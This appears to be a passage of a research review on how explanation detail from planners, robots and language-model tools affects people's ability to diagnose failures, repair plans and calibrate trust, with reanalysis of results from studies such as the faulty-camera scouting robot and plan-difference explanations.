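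Sixty-five people chose questions from a fixed set and received templated answers that listed every relevant conflict or every way to resolve it. Another 66 could ask questions in their own words. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, interpreted each question, passed it to the program that computed the conflicts, and selected or summarised the results. Both groups had 15 minutes and could see which goals each plan achieved, but not the plan itself.

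| | Templates | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average points, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who found the best plan | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The plans were about equally good. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the reported spread of scores, runs from 1.2 points in favour of templates to 1.8 points in favour of conversation. But people in the conversation group gave significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations helped them improve their plans and made the task easier.

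Both the form and the amount of information differed between the groups. The language model could turn one question, such as whether there was room for any other goals, into a separate query about each missing goal, so the average of 11.4 questions became 41.7 queries, almost twice as many as in the template group. People in the conversation group may have received information about more of the conflicts, but less detail about each. The language model also suggested questions, which made up about 62% of those people asked. Any of these differences could explain the higher ratings.

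In the conversation group, people who asked more questions reached higher totals (correlation 0.33, p = .007), but this pattern did not appear with templates. Asking more questions may have helped people plan, or more motivated people may have both asked more questions and planned more carefully.

Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, because the earlier research had already made that comparison. They did not check whether the language model's summaries were accurate, but they checked 100 of the questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly.

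### Finding out why a robot is stuck

When a robot fails partway through a task, a person may need to fix the problem. If the robot cannot pick up a screw, the person might have to refill the screw container, move it closer or clear the camera's view. Someone who misidentifies the cause will probably choose the wrong remedy.

In an experiment on choosing remedies, people without expertise could identify a robot's errors and provide solutions when explanations included the context of the failure and the robot's earlier actions (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*). This is direct evidence that the right details can help people repair failures as well as diagnose them. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which cites the experiment, does not report how large the benefit was or how much each kind of detail contributed.

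Their own study tested only diagnosis. They showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a tray. In each video, an experimenter caused a problem by emptying the screw bin, moving it or leaving the tray out of reach. The robot gave one of three messages:

- It could not complete its task.
- It could not complete one step because an action had failed, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it had not been able to detect one. It gave this message after the failure.
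- It would not be able to complete a step because of a problem it had noticed. It gave this message before attempting the action that would fail.

People then chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many were right.

| Message | Bin empty | Bin moved | Tray out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failed | 24% | 59% | 33% |
| Which action failed | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| What the problem was | 63% | 73% | 81% |

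The message about the problem was significantly better than the other two in every video. The message about the failed action was better than the bare announcement in two videos, but made no significant difference when the bin had moved. When the bin was empty, it also misled just over half of those who heard it into thinking that the bin contained screws the robot could not detect. The message was true, since the robot had not detected a screw, but someone who believed this might adjust the camera instead of refilling the bin.

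The most successful message differed from the others in both timing and content, so it is unclear how much the early warning contributed. Content seems more likely to explain the better diagnoses, because the message named the problem people had to identify. Still, 19% to 37% of the people who heard it chose the wrong cause. Nobody in this study had to help the robot, so the study doesn't show how many of those who chose the right cause would have fixed the problem.

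### Naming the broken rule

A planning tool can help people revise a plan by showing them which of their requirements the plan fails to meet. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for plans written by a language model, such as plans for a family holiday or a dinner party. Users write their requirements in ordinary language and mark each one as a hard rule or a flexible preference.

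The tool translates hard rules into formal logic and uses a program called a model checker to test whether the plan obeys them. The user sees a list of any broken rules. For preferences, a language model rates the plan from one to five stars and explains the rating in writing.

Twelve people used the full tool and three reduced versions of it. The table compares each reduced version with the full tool. "Rounds of changes" is the number of times people went back to fix their requirements.

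| Version | Ratings | Rounds of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | No significant difference | More (p = .018) |
| Hard rules only | Less useful (p = .007) and less satisfying (p = .041) | Fewer (p < .001) |
| Neither | Worse performance, less useful and less satisfying (all p < .01) | More (p < .001) |

A list of broken rules shows the user what to fix, but some people got little help from the written explanations for preferences. In interviews, five described these explanations as wordy, full of jargon or more like opinions than advice they could act on. Another five said the explanations had little effect on which plan they chose. One person asked how a plan could earn five stars when it had broken hard rules.

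The short lists and the written reasons covered different kinds of requirement, so these comments do not show that short lists are better in general. A requirement such as "keep a relaxing pace" would be hard to reduce to a rule that a plan either obeys or breaks. A fair comparison would use the same broken rule for everyone, giving some people only its name and others a full explanation of why the plan breaks it.

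The researchers measured how useful and satisfying people found the tool and how often they changed their requirements, but not whether their final plans met those requirements. Fewer rounds of changes could mean people fixed problems efficiently or gave up sooner. With hard rules only, each check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from making more changes.

A list of broken rules can also give false reassurance. Lee and colleagues examined 36 translated rules and found four with a missing condition. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking, but the translation only required this to happen at some point. A plan to serve the snack after dinner would have passed. Six participants were frustrated when the tool misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one called it "a deal breaker".

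Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, also tried the tool on tasks from their own work. They relied far more on hard rules, which suited budgets, deadlines and regulations. The study again used ratings and interviews to record how well they thought the tool worked, but did not measure whether it improved their plans.

### Editing a plan or describing the change

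*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured successful repairs. Its tool shows a plan as a diagram of smaller tasks for several AI agents, with arrows for the information that passes between them. Thirteen people from an industry research laboratory each received eight questions, such as what the average tuition fee is at top universities. Each question came with a starting plan that could contain errors, and participants had to revise the plan and use it to produce the right answer.

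Each person used two versions of the tool. In both, they could edit the diagram directly or write feedback for a language model to use in rewriting the whole plan. The fuller version also let them write feedback about a selected part of the plan, and merge or split tasks with the model's help. Plans were slightly better with the basic version, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

Every participant could both edit the diagram and write feedback, so the study cannot show which leads to better repairs. Participants found written feedback less mentally demanding, but felt that direct edits matched their intentions more closely. They also saw feedback on the whole plan as risky, because the model might change parts that were already right. Many used both, with feedback for broad changes and edits for local repairs.

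People who gave written feedback usually worked out the repair themselves. Of their 178 messages, 169 told the model what to change, and the other nine described what was wrong. Someone who has found a fault but doesn't know how to fix it could only describe the problem, so the study provides little evidence of how well the tool serves that person.

Ten of the 13 participants inspected and corrected the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. As the sessions went on, people checked intermediate results less and became more willing to accept plausible-looking answers. The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours, so tiredness may explain much of this change.

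He and colleagues also tested the language model's part in the repair without participants. They damaged correct plans in known ways, then gave the model feedback describing exactly how to reverse the damage. For arithmetic problems, they ran the revised plans to check the answers.

| How the model revised the plan | Right answers, all repairs | Right answers, adding a missing task |
|---|---|---|
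| Rewrote the whole plan | 84% | 86% |
| Rewrote the selected part, with the whole plan visible | 66% | 38% |
| Turned the feedback into a series of edits | 55% | 27% |
| Rewrote the selected part, without seeing the rest | 55% | 13% |

The percentages exclude revisions that the tool could not apply, including 53 of the 250 attempts to turn feedback into edits. Rewriting only the selected part left the rest of the plan unchanged, as a cautious user would want, but the new part often failed to work with the old ones. Even with the most successful method and a perfect description of the repair, about one plan in six gave the wrong answer.

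## Do fuller explanations of robot behaviour produce warranted trust?

Explanations often raise people's reported trust in a robot, but this is an improvement only if people also get better at following the robot when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In experiments with a scouting robot that had a faulty camera, some explanations helped people do both, and their content mattered more than their length. The other robot experiments are less informative, mostly because they did not compare people's trust with how often the robot was right.

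### More trust and better-placed trust

A person's trust can seem to match a robot's reliability even when they choose at random which advice to follow. If the robot's advice is right 80% of the time and the person follows a random 80% of it, they will be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. They would be right 80% of the time if they always followed the robot.

Many papers report only how often people followed the robot overall (*F*) and how often their own decisions were correct (*C*). If there are only two options, these averages are enough to work out how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Let *r* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that people follow, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

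*F* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*w*

*C* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Solving these equations gives

*w* = ½ [1 + (*F* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

*a* = (*F* + *C* − 1 + *r*) ÷ 2*r*.

An explanation makes trust better placed if it raises *a* without raising *w*, or lowers *w* without lowering *a*.

### A scout with a faulty camera

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had people search eight buildings in each of three simulated missions. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and meant searching the whole town again, but the gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off.

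The robot estimated the probability of danger from a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared each building safe or dangerous, depending on which declaration had the better expected result. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it wrongly declared about one in six buildings to be safe.

Some people heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard either what each sensor had detected or how confident the robot was, for example "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The robot's confidence fell when the faulty camera's readings conflicted with the other sensors', so a low figure was a useful warning.

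The table shows the results for the faulty robot. The last two rows are calculated with the equations above.

| | Verdict only | With sensor readings | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Successful missions | 52% | 94% | 97% |
| Advice followed | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 87% | 92% |
| Right advice followed | 78% | 91% | 96% |
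| Wrong advice followed | 57% | 34% | 28% |

Both explanations significantly improved trust ratings, successful missions and correct decisions. The difference in how often people followed the robot overall was not significant, but people followed more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice, changes that partly cancel out in the overall rate. The calculated rates are approximate because people who died during a mission searched some buildings twice, but the pattern is what warranted trust should produce.

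When the robot gave no explanation, people would have decided correctly more often, about 83% of the time, if they had always followed its advice. Instead, they ignored a lot of its correct advice and followed more than half of its wrong advice.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When the robots gave confidence figures, people rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 and the perfect robot's at 6.18, although the faulty robot was wrong about one building in six. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations increased trust in the faulty robot by making it more useful. That is reasonable, but someone who trusted both robots equally might wrongly rely on the faulty one if it stopped giving its confidence. Similarly, in LeMasurier and colleagues' study of the robot that could not pick up a screw, people trusted the robot that warned of problems in advance more than robots that explained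 failures afterwards.

Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right. People followed 93% of its advice when they heard only the verdict and 88% when they also heard its confidence.

### The sensor that made the difference

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a companion paper, appears to cover mostly the same participants but adds an explanation that didn't work. That explanation reported the readings from the chemical sensor and camera but not the microphone, and described the effect of wearing protective gear.

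| Faulty robot | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% |

People who were given two of the robot's sensor readings did no better than people who were given only its verdict. They could learn that the camera was unreliable, but they could not tell which of the buildings the robot called safe contained gunmen. People who were also given the microphone reading could notice when it had picked up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera had detected nobody.

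The three-sensor version also left out the advice about gear and was tested later, with new participants. These differences might have contributed to the result, but the microphone is the most plausible explanation because it gave people evidence they could act on.

Excluding participants may have exaggerated the benefit. Everyone the researchers removed for incomplete data had received an explanation. They assigned 100 people to the three-sensor and confidence versions but analysed only 81, including 37 of the 50 who worked with the faulty robot. If the 13 excluded from that group were the people who found the explanations hardest to use, the averages are too high. Even if those 13 had made only half their decisions correctly, though, the average for all 50 would have been about 79%, still above the 72% for people who heard only the verdict.

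### Better decisions with a worse diagnosis

In *Is It My Looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested the confidence figures again with 61 students at a US military school. Each student completed eight 15-building missions, four with confidence figures and four without. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. The last two rows are again calculated from the averages.

| | Verdict only | With confidence |
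|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the faulty part | 41% | 28% |
| Advice followed | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |
| Right advice followed | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong advice followed | About 100% | About 35% |

All of the measured differences were significant. Trust ratings rose while people followed the robot less, so the ratings would have predicted people's behaviour poorly. In the 2016 experiment, by contrast, people with confidence figures followed the faulty robot slightly more often than people without them. Decisions improved in both experiments, so the overall rate of following a robot is weak evidence of whether trust is warranted.

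Wang and colleagues point out that when the students knew the robot's confidence, they followed it 79% of the time, close to the 80% of the time that it was right. As the random example shows, this match alone is weak evidence of warranted trust. Stronger evidence is that students rejected far more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

Students who saw confidence figures felt they understood the robot better but were worse at naming the part that needed repair. The researchers suggest that these students could rely on the number, while students without it had to work out what was wrong. This tradeoff might suit a supervisor who only has to decide whether to enter a building, but it would not suit someone who has to fix the robot. Sensor readings might help with both jobs, but the 2018 study did not include them and the 2016 experiment did not test whether people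 could identify the faulty sensor.

Confidence figures may have helped here, unlike in Tatasciore's 2024 vehicle experiment, because even the less confident recommendations there were more likely to be right than wrong. Low confidence alone never justified rejecting one. In the scouting task, a low figure could justify caution even when the robot was probably right. An injury in the 2018 version cost 180 seconds, and putting the gear on and taking it off cost 40. If the robot declares a building safe with confidence *c*, and this figure is accurate, wearing the gear saves time on average when

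(1 − *c*) × 180 > 40,

which is when *c* is below about 78%. If the robot is 70% confident, for example, entering without gear has an expected cost of 54 seconds. The robot's confidence can therefore change what a person should do without changing which outcome is more likely.

The 2018 study also varied the robot's appearance and whether it admitted its mistakes and promised to learn from them. Participants trusted a dog-like robot less than a machine-like one after the first mission, but not after later ones. The promise did not significantly affect trust or decisions overall, though there was weak evidence (p = .054) that it raised trust when the robot gave no confidence figures. Any such increase would have been unwarranted for the rest of that mission, because the robot kept the same faulty sensor.

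### Watching a robot open a bottle

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations of a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot had learned from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a force-sensing glove. It combined a planner, which had learned the usual order of actions, with a model that used the forces on the robot's gripper to choose the next action.

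The 150 participants watched two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. Each of the five groups saw something different beside the videos:

- a live diagram of the planner's actions, such as grasp, push and twist
- a live picture of the forces on the gripper
- both live displays
- a short written summary after each attempt
- nothing

People then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards they watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table gives p-values for comparisons with the group that saw no explanation.

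| Explanation | Higher trust | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and forces | p = .019 | p = .002 |
| Actions | p = .027 | p = .004 |
| Written summary | Not significant | p = .036 |
| Forces | Not significant | Not significant |

The two groups that saw the planner's actions also trusted the robot significantly more than the group that read the summary. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that detailed, real-time explanations build trust better than summaries. But the summary came after the action and the diagrams during it, so timing may matter as well as detail. The summary group did not predict significantly worse than the groups with diagrams.

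The evidence for better prediction is stronger than the evidence for higher trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the researchers do not mention correcting for them. Multiplying each p-value by ten leaves only the two best prediction results below .05, at .02 and .04. The corrected values for trust are .19 or higher.

It is also unclear whether more trust was warranted. Everyone saw the same robot succeed once and fail once. People who saw the planner choose sensible actions may have learned something about its ability, but nobody had to predict whether the robot would open the next bottle. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust because they think a more predictable robot deserves more trust. However, people can also confidently predict a robot's mistakes, such as twisting a cap it should have pushed.

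The force display contained the finest detail in the experiment, but it didn't clearly help observers by itself. The robot, however, opened significantly more bottles when it used both the planner and the forces than when it used the planner alone (p = .0015). So information that improves a robot's performance doesn't necessarily help an observer predict what the robot will do. A coloured picture of pressure on a gripper is hard to turn into a prediction unless the viewer already knows that a firm push unlocks the cap.

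### Leaving a robot alone

Trust can also show in people's willingness to get on with their own tasks while a robot does its job. Researchers call this neglect tolerance, and Rosenthal and Carter (2020) measured it in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a large illustrated map beside them. They could not pause the game and had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as one with a comet. Watching the robot more closely meant pressing fewer keys in the game or crashing more often.

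The researchers told half the participants that the robot was programmed to avoid these squares, and told the others only which squares to report. Each person saw three trials on different maps, and the robot entered a forbidden square in two of them.

The explanation had no significant effect over the whole experiment, but its effect differed between maps for key presses (p = .045) and crashes (p = .014). On the first two maps, people with the explanation tended to press more keys and crash less. By the third map, the difference had almost disappeared. The differences on individual maps were not significant, so this is weak evidence that an explanation helps people leave an unfamiliar robot alone.

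Neglecting the robot is warranted only if people still notice its errors. A person who ignored it completely would score well at Snake but miss every error. In this experiment, people generally reported errors quickly and accurately, and the explanation did not significantly change how long they took to report them. Any extra attention they gave the game therefore seems to have done no harm, although the robot made more mistakes than its description might have led people to expect.

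Trust ratings fell after errors, but the explanation had no clear effect on them, as with the causal explanations in the StarCraft II experiment. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that their game detected changes in trust that questionnaires missed. They may be right, but people could also have played differently because they understood the task better. Only people who had heard the explanation rated the robot as significantly more likely to be malfunctioning after an error than after an error-free trial. This suggests that the explanation gave them a standard for judging the robot.

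### More detail for more experienced players

The right amount of detail may depend on the reader. People who play a lot of video games may be able to take in more information during a fast task. Zhou (2023) tested this idea in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*. Forty-two people worked with an agent on a simulated search-and-rescue task, with explanations at two levels of detail. Zhou divided them into three levels of gaming expertise, based on how often they played and how well they did in a practice task.

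The thesis found no evidence that matching the amount of information to people's expertise improved their experience. People who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations. The experiment averaged only 14 people at each level, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured trust by questionnaire, so it could not show whether either amount of detail led people to rely on the agent at the right times.

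Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, varied the soundness and completeness of explanations of autonomous underwater vehicles, which operators cannot watch directly. They concluded that it was best to give several possible reasons and keep each one short. But the study was mainly about whether operators formed a clear mental model, which doesn't establish that they would trust a vehicle only when it was right.

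### A success rate or a description of what might happen

Instead of describing its steps, a robot can say how likely it is to succeed. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied this kind of information for robot foundation models, general-purpose systems that let a robot attempt many tasks from a user's instructions. Their main analysis covered 101 people, who considered 16 household tasks such as stacking cups and closing an oven door. For each task, people saw some combination of four facts, or none of them:

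- the robot's estimated success rate
- the most likely way it would fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a past failure on a similar task

They then watched the robot succeed or fail, with the outcome drawn at random according to its real success rate.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed (p < .001). Those who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. This is a modest result. They would have been right about 66% of the time by always predicting success, since that was the robots' actual average success rate, and about 76% of the time by predicting success only when the estimate was above 50%.

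The 61.9% may understate how well people used the estimate. The researchers inferred people's predictions from whether they agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. Agreement counted as predicting success, and disagreement or a neutral answer counted as predicting failure. A person who thought success was slightly more likely than failure might well have chosen "neutral".

In another respect, the test favoured the robots' estimates, which were really success rates measured in published evaluations and presented as if the robots had worked them out. A robot facing a new task would have to make a real estimate, which could be badly wrong. Results from similar tasks are an imperfect substitute. For example, the researchers paired moving a can of soup to a refrigerator with moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The robot succeeded in four out of five attempts at the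 first task but only one at the second.

People felt more comfortable with a robot when its success rates were higher, which suggests their trust was warranted, because the rates were real. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable or significantly improve their predictions, though 63% found the estimated failures useful and 71% found the past ones useful. They may have been right, since an owner who knows that a robot might drop a vase can be ready to catch it, even without knowing how often the robot will drop it.

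The diagram of the bottle-opening robot's actions helped people predict its next move, but a robot can carry out a predictable sequence and still fail to open the bottle. A success rate helps a supervisor decide whether to let the robot start, while a list of steps helps them notice when it departs from its plan. In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, participants could not stop the robot or help it. An experiment that allowed both could test whether people choose better tasks for the robot when they know its success rate, and whether they intervene at better moments when they know its steps or likely failures.

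## How much detail do people give and ask for?

People who explain why one plan is worse than another usually give causes, often more than one. When people compare explanations written for them, they tend to prefer the fuller ones, unless the extra text is repetitive or obvious. A designer could decide how much detail to include by copying how people explain plans or by asking which explanations they prefer, but these studies did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict a planner's actions or find its mistakes.

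### Why the unrefrigerated truck takes longer

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people the best plan for each of four tasks. Twice for each task, participants imagined adding a restriction, such as having to use a particular truck, and explained why it made the plan longer or the task impossible.

In one task, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The drive takes 10 minutes between the depot and the grocer, 15 between the grocer and the butcher, and 20 between the depot and the butcher, over a bridge. The meat spoils if it is unrefrigerated for more than 21 minutes.

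In a small refrigerated truck, the driver goes to the grocer first and drives for 10 + 15 = 25 minutes. In a small unrefrigerated truck, the meat would spoil on that route, so the driver has to go to the butcher first and drives for 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. Someone who says only that the unrefrigerated truck takes a longer route has described the difference but not its cause.

A program can look for the cause by removing a condition from the task and planning again for each truck. If the two plans then take the same time, that condition helped to cause the difference. Researchers call the simplified task an abstraction. Krarup and colleagues use two measures to judge each removal:

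convergence = 1 − (difference after removal ÷ difference before removal)

perturbation = change in the cost of the original plan ÷ its cost before removal.

A removal that explains the whole difference has a convergence of 1. If it also leaves the original plan's cost unchanged, its perturbation is 0. These examples count only driving time:

| Condition removed | Refrigerated truck | Unrefrigerated truck | Convergence | Perturbation |
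|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | | |
| Time limit on the meat | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Weight limit on the bridge | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| All driving times | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 1 | 1 |

The time limit on the meat is the best explanation of the three. The weight limit is irrelevant because both trucks are light enough to cross the bridge. Removing all driving times makes the plans equal but also changes the original plan's cost.

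### Often more than one cause

Participants wrote 160 explanations, mostly a couple of sentences long. The researchers removed each condition or duration that a participant mentioned and checked how this affected the plans. They found at least one condition or duration to remove in 151 explanations (94%). This high percentage is not very informative, because a condition or duration counted even if removing it made no difference, and it would be hard to explain a plan without mentioning one. A more informative figure is the 123 explanations (77%) that gave a cause. The other 37 only described how the plans differed.

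Krarup and colleagues had expected each explanation to correspond to a single abstraction. Of the 151 explanations that contained any, 71 had one, 43 had two, 30 had three and seven had four or five. Slightly less than half therefore had only one, which did not support the hypothesis (p = .26). The researchers still recommend that automatic explanations be minimal, but these results don't show that people naturally stop at one abstraction.

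Another question about the delivery task asked why it becomes impossible with a large unrefrigerated truck, and the answers suggest why people might give more detail. This truck is too heavy for the bridge, so it has to go past the grocer, and the meat spoils on the way. Removing the time limit on the meat would be enough to solve the problem, so a program looking for a single cause could stop there. But 16 of the 20 participants mentioned the truck's weight. Lifting the weight limit would make the delivery possible but still slower than with the refrigerated truck, so the weight is only part of the cause. People may mention it because someone who hears only that the meat would spoil may wonder why the driver doesn't take the bridge.

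People's explanations can also be wrong. Of the 265 reasons the researchers extracted, 48 had no effect on the difference between the plans. For one question, about why a satellite took longer to photograph its targets, 27 of the 42 reasons were irrelevant. Participants often blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite could do this while doing other things. A designer who copied people's explanations would copy these mistakes too.

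The researchers report that 159 of the reasons explained the whole difference and that 127 of those left the cost of the original plan unchanged, but the entries in their table add up to 144. Both 127 and 144 are probably too high, because the table includes explanations based on driving time, and removing driving time would also shorten the original plan.

About 29% of the explanation text compared plans or described imagined alternatives, which a list of the chosen plan's actions would leave out.

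These results come from only 20 people, and the significance tests treat each person's eight explanations as independent. The number of causes may also depend on the instructions, since people who explained robot routes by correcting a map included much less when asked to be brief. The study had no listeners, so it does not show whether explanations with two causes help more than those with one.

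### Questions about single actions

The questions people ask also suggest how much detail they want. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people who watched videos of three planning scenarios. All but 11 were "why" questions.

| What people asked about | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why an action was in the plan | 75 |
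| Why the planner used one action instead of another | 35 |
| Why an action was missing | 17 |
| When an action happened, or in what order | 24 |
| Other | 17 |

People mostly wanted a reason for one particular step. A planner that could give such reasons on request might not need to explain every step in advance, though people can ask only about steps they have noticed.

The researchers classify 90% of the questions as contrastive, meaning they ask why the planner did one thing rather than another. But in the largest group, the alternative is just leaving the action out, which a researcher could read into almost any question about an action. People often leave the alternative unstated, so a planner may answer a different question from the one they meant.

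The 2021 study also presents a tool that answers a question about a plan by making a new one. For example, a warehouse robot prepares a shelf eight minutes into its plan, and the user asks why it doesn't wait at least eight minutes longer. The tool makes a plan in which the robot waits and shows it beside the original, with the differences in colour. In the new plan, the robot gets in another robot's way and delays a delivery by 7.5 minutes.

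The comparison shows users what would happen, but they have to work out why by following the two robots' actions. Most people in the 2026 study included a cause when they explained such differences, so adding a sentence about the blocked shelf might help. Krarup and colleagues report that people who tried the tool in a second study quickly reached the plans they wanted. That is encouraging, but people can reach a plan they like without being able to tell whether it will work.

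### The cause or an example of failure

When a task is impossible, there is no successful plan to describe. A planner could instead show people several failed attempts, or name a step that any successful plan would need but that cannot be achieved. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for finding such a step. Suppose four friends want to share a taxi, but a new city rule limits taxis to two passengers. Any plan to carry all four would have to get a third passenger into the taxi, so the planner can name this as the step that cannot happen.

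The method first finds the simplest version of the task that is still impossible. It then removes one more detail, which makes the task possible, and lists the steps that every plan for this easier version must include. Finally, it puts the detail back and finds the first step on the list that the planner can no longer achieve.

The researchers tested people's preferences with an imaginary conversation about delivering a package. One person suggested a different kind of plan, and participants chose the best explanation of why it was impossible. Two groups saw different sets of options:

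| Explanation | First group (39 people) | Second group (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle only | 51% | 31% |
| Obstacle and one failed plan | 44% | 44% |
| Three failed plans | 5% | Not offered |
| One failed plan | Not offered | 25% |

Hardly anyone wanted three failed plans without the obstacle. This could be because that option was long or because it left out the general reason. The second group provides a better test of whether people wanted to know the obstacle, because all of its options were fairly short. In that group, 75% chose an explanation that included the obstacle, compared with the 67% expected from random choice, since two of the three options included it. A result at least this high would occur by chance about one time in ten.

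The first group slightly preferred the obstacle alone, while the second group preferred to have an example as well, so the results do not show a clear preference for the shortest explanation either. Some people may find a general reason easier to follow when they see how it rules out a particular plan. Participants only chose between explanations and did not have to suggest a plan that would avoid the obstacle.

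### Useful links and needless repetition

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, varied the kind of detail more systematically. Their program explains conclusions about weather and shipping, such as why a ship is probably fishing illegally. It does not explain plans, but its chains of reasoning raise the same question about what to leave out. The program can shorten an explanation in three ways:

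- It can remove repeated facts and trivial logical steps.
- It can remove the rules that connect the facts to the conclusion.
- It can remove background knowledge, such as the fact that 35 degrees is hotter than 25.

In one example, a ship without permission to transfer fish meets a refrigerated cargo ship far from shore. A reader may not see why this counts as illegal fishing unless told that an unauthorised transfer at sea is enough.

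The researchers recruited 123 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 111. Each person compared six pairs of explanations and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on five statements about understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. The table shows the average satisfaction ratings for four of the nine types of comparison.

| What the shorter version left out | Shorter version | Longer version | p |
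|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and trivial steps | 5.57 | 5.14 | .67 |
| Background knowledge | 5.77 | 5.71 | .51 |
| Connecting rules | 5.09 | 5.74 | .011 |
| Connecting rules and background knowledge | 4.95 | 6.24 | < .001 |

People generally preferred the longer explanations, but the benefit seems to have come mainly from the connecting rules. Adding background knowledge made little difference when the rules were present, but when both versions lacked them, people were significantly more satisfied with the version that included background knowledge. Each type of comparison used different examples, so the examples may account for some of these differences.

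Ratings can be misleading, because repeating facts may be enough to make an explanation seem more complete. About 65% of people said the longest version added no helpful information to the shorter one. Even so, they rated it higher for sufficient detail (5.89 against 5.51) and completeness (5.89 against 5.35). The researchers call the differences between these two versions not significant, but their table gives p = .018 for both ratings.

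Five industry experts with a defence background also took part. They tended to rate the longer explanations higher, but all advised against repetition, common-sense facts and spelling out every logical step. One found the definition of illegal fishing essential because it was not obvious that a ship could break the law without catching any fish. Five people are too few to show how experts' preferences differ from other people's, but their comments suggest that even experts may need a definition when a word has a technical meaning.

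Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not whether the explanations were useful for making decisions. Participants also saw both versions together, so they could notice what the shorter one lacked. Someone who sees only the shorter version may be satisfied because they don't know anything is missing.

### When people get the detail they asked for

People may not agree on what counts as detailed. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to explain plans for teams of robots and people on a construction site and a farm. They asked 32 people to judge whether an explanation was detailed or a summary. Of the 19 who read a construction explanation meant to be highly detailed, 12 called it a summary. For the detailed farm explanation, 13 of 19 readers judged it correctly. The researchers suggest that length is hard to judge without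 another explanation for comparison.

Participants then chose the level of detail, tone and format they wanted, and the language model wrote a new explanation to match. Compared with the first explanation, ratings for the level of detail changed as follows:

| | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 14 people | 6 people | 12 people |
| Farm | 14 people | 8 people | 10 people |

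Giving people the detail they asked for therefore did little to improve their ratings. The comparison is rough because the first question was whether the level of detail was appropriate and the second was whether it was better. The language model may also not have followed the request closely. Still, a settings menu with "short" and "detailed" options may not be enough to give people what they want.

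Vázquez and colleagues also tested whether readers could tell which audience an explanation was written for. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations and labelled each as written for AI experts, finance and administrative staff, or non-experts, or answered that they were unsure. They identified the intended audience 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for the farm. Guessing randomly among the three audiences would be right 33.3% of the time.

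| Intended audience | Construction | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Finance and administrative staff | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-experts | 36.7% | 23.3% |

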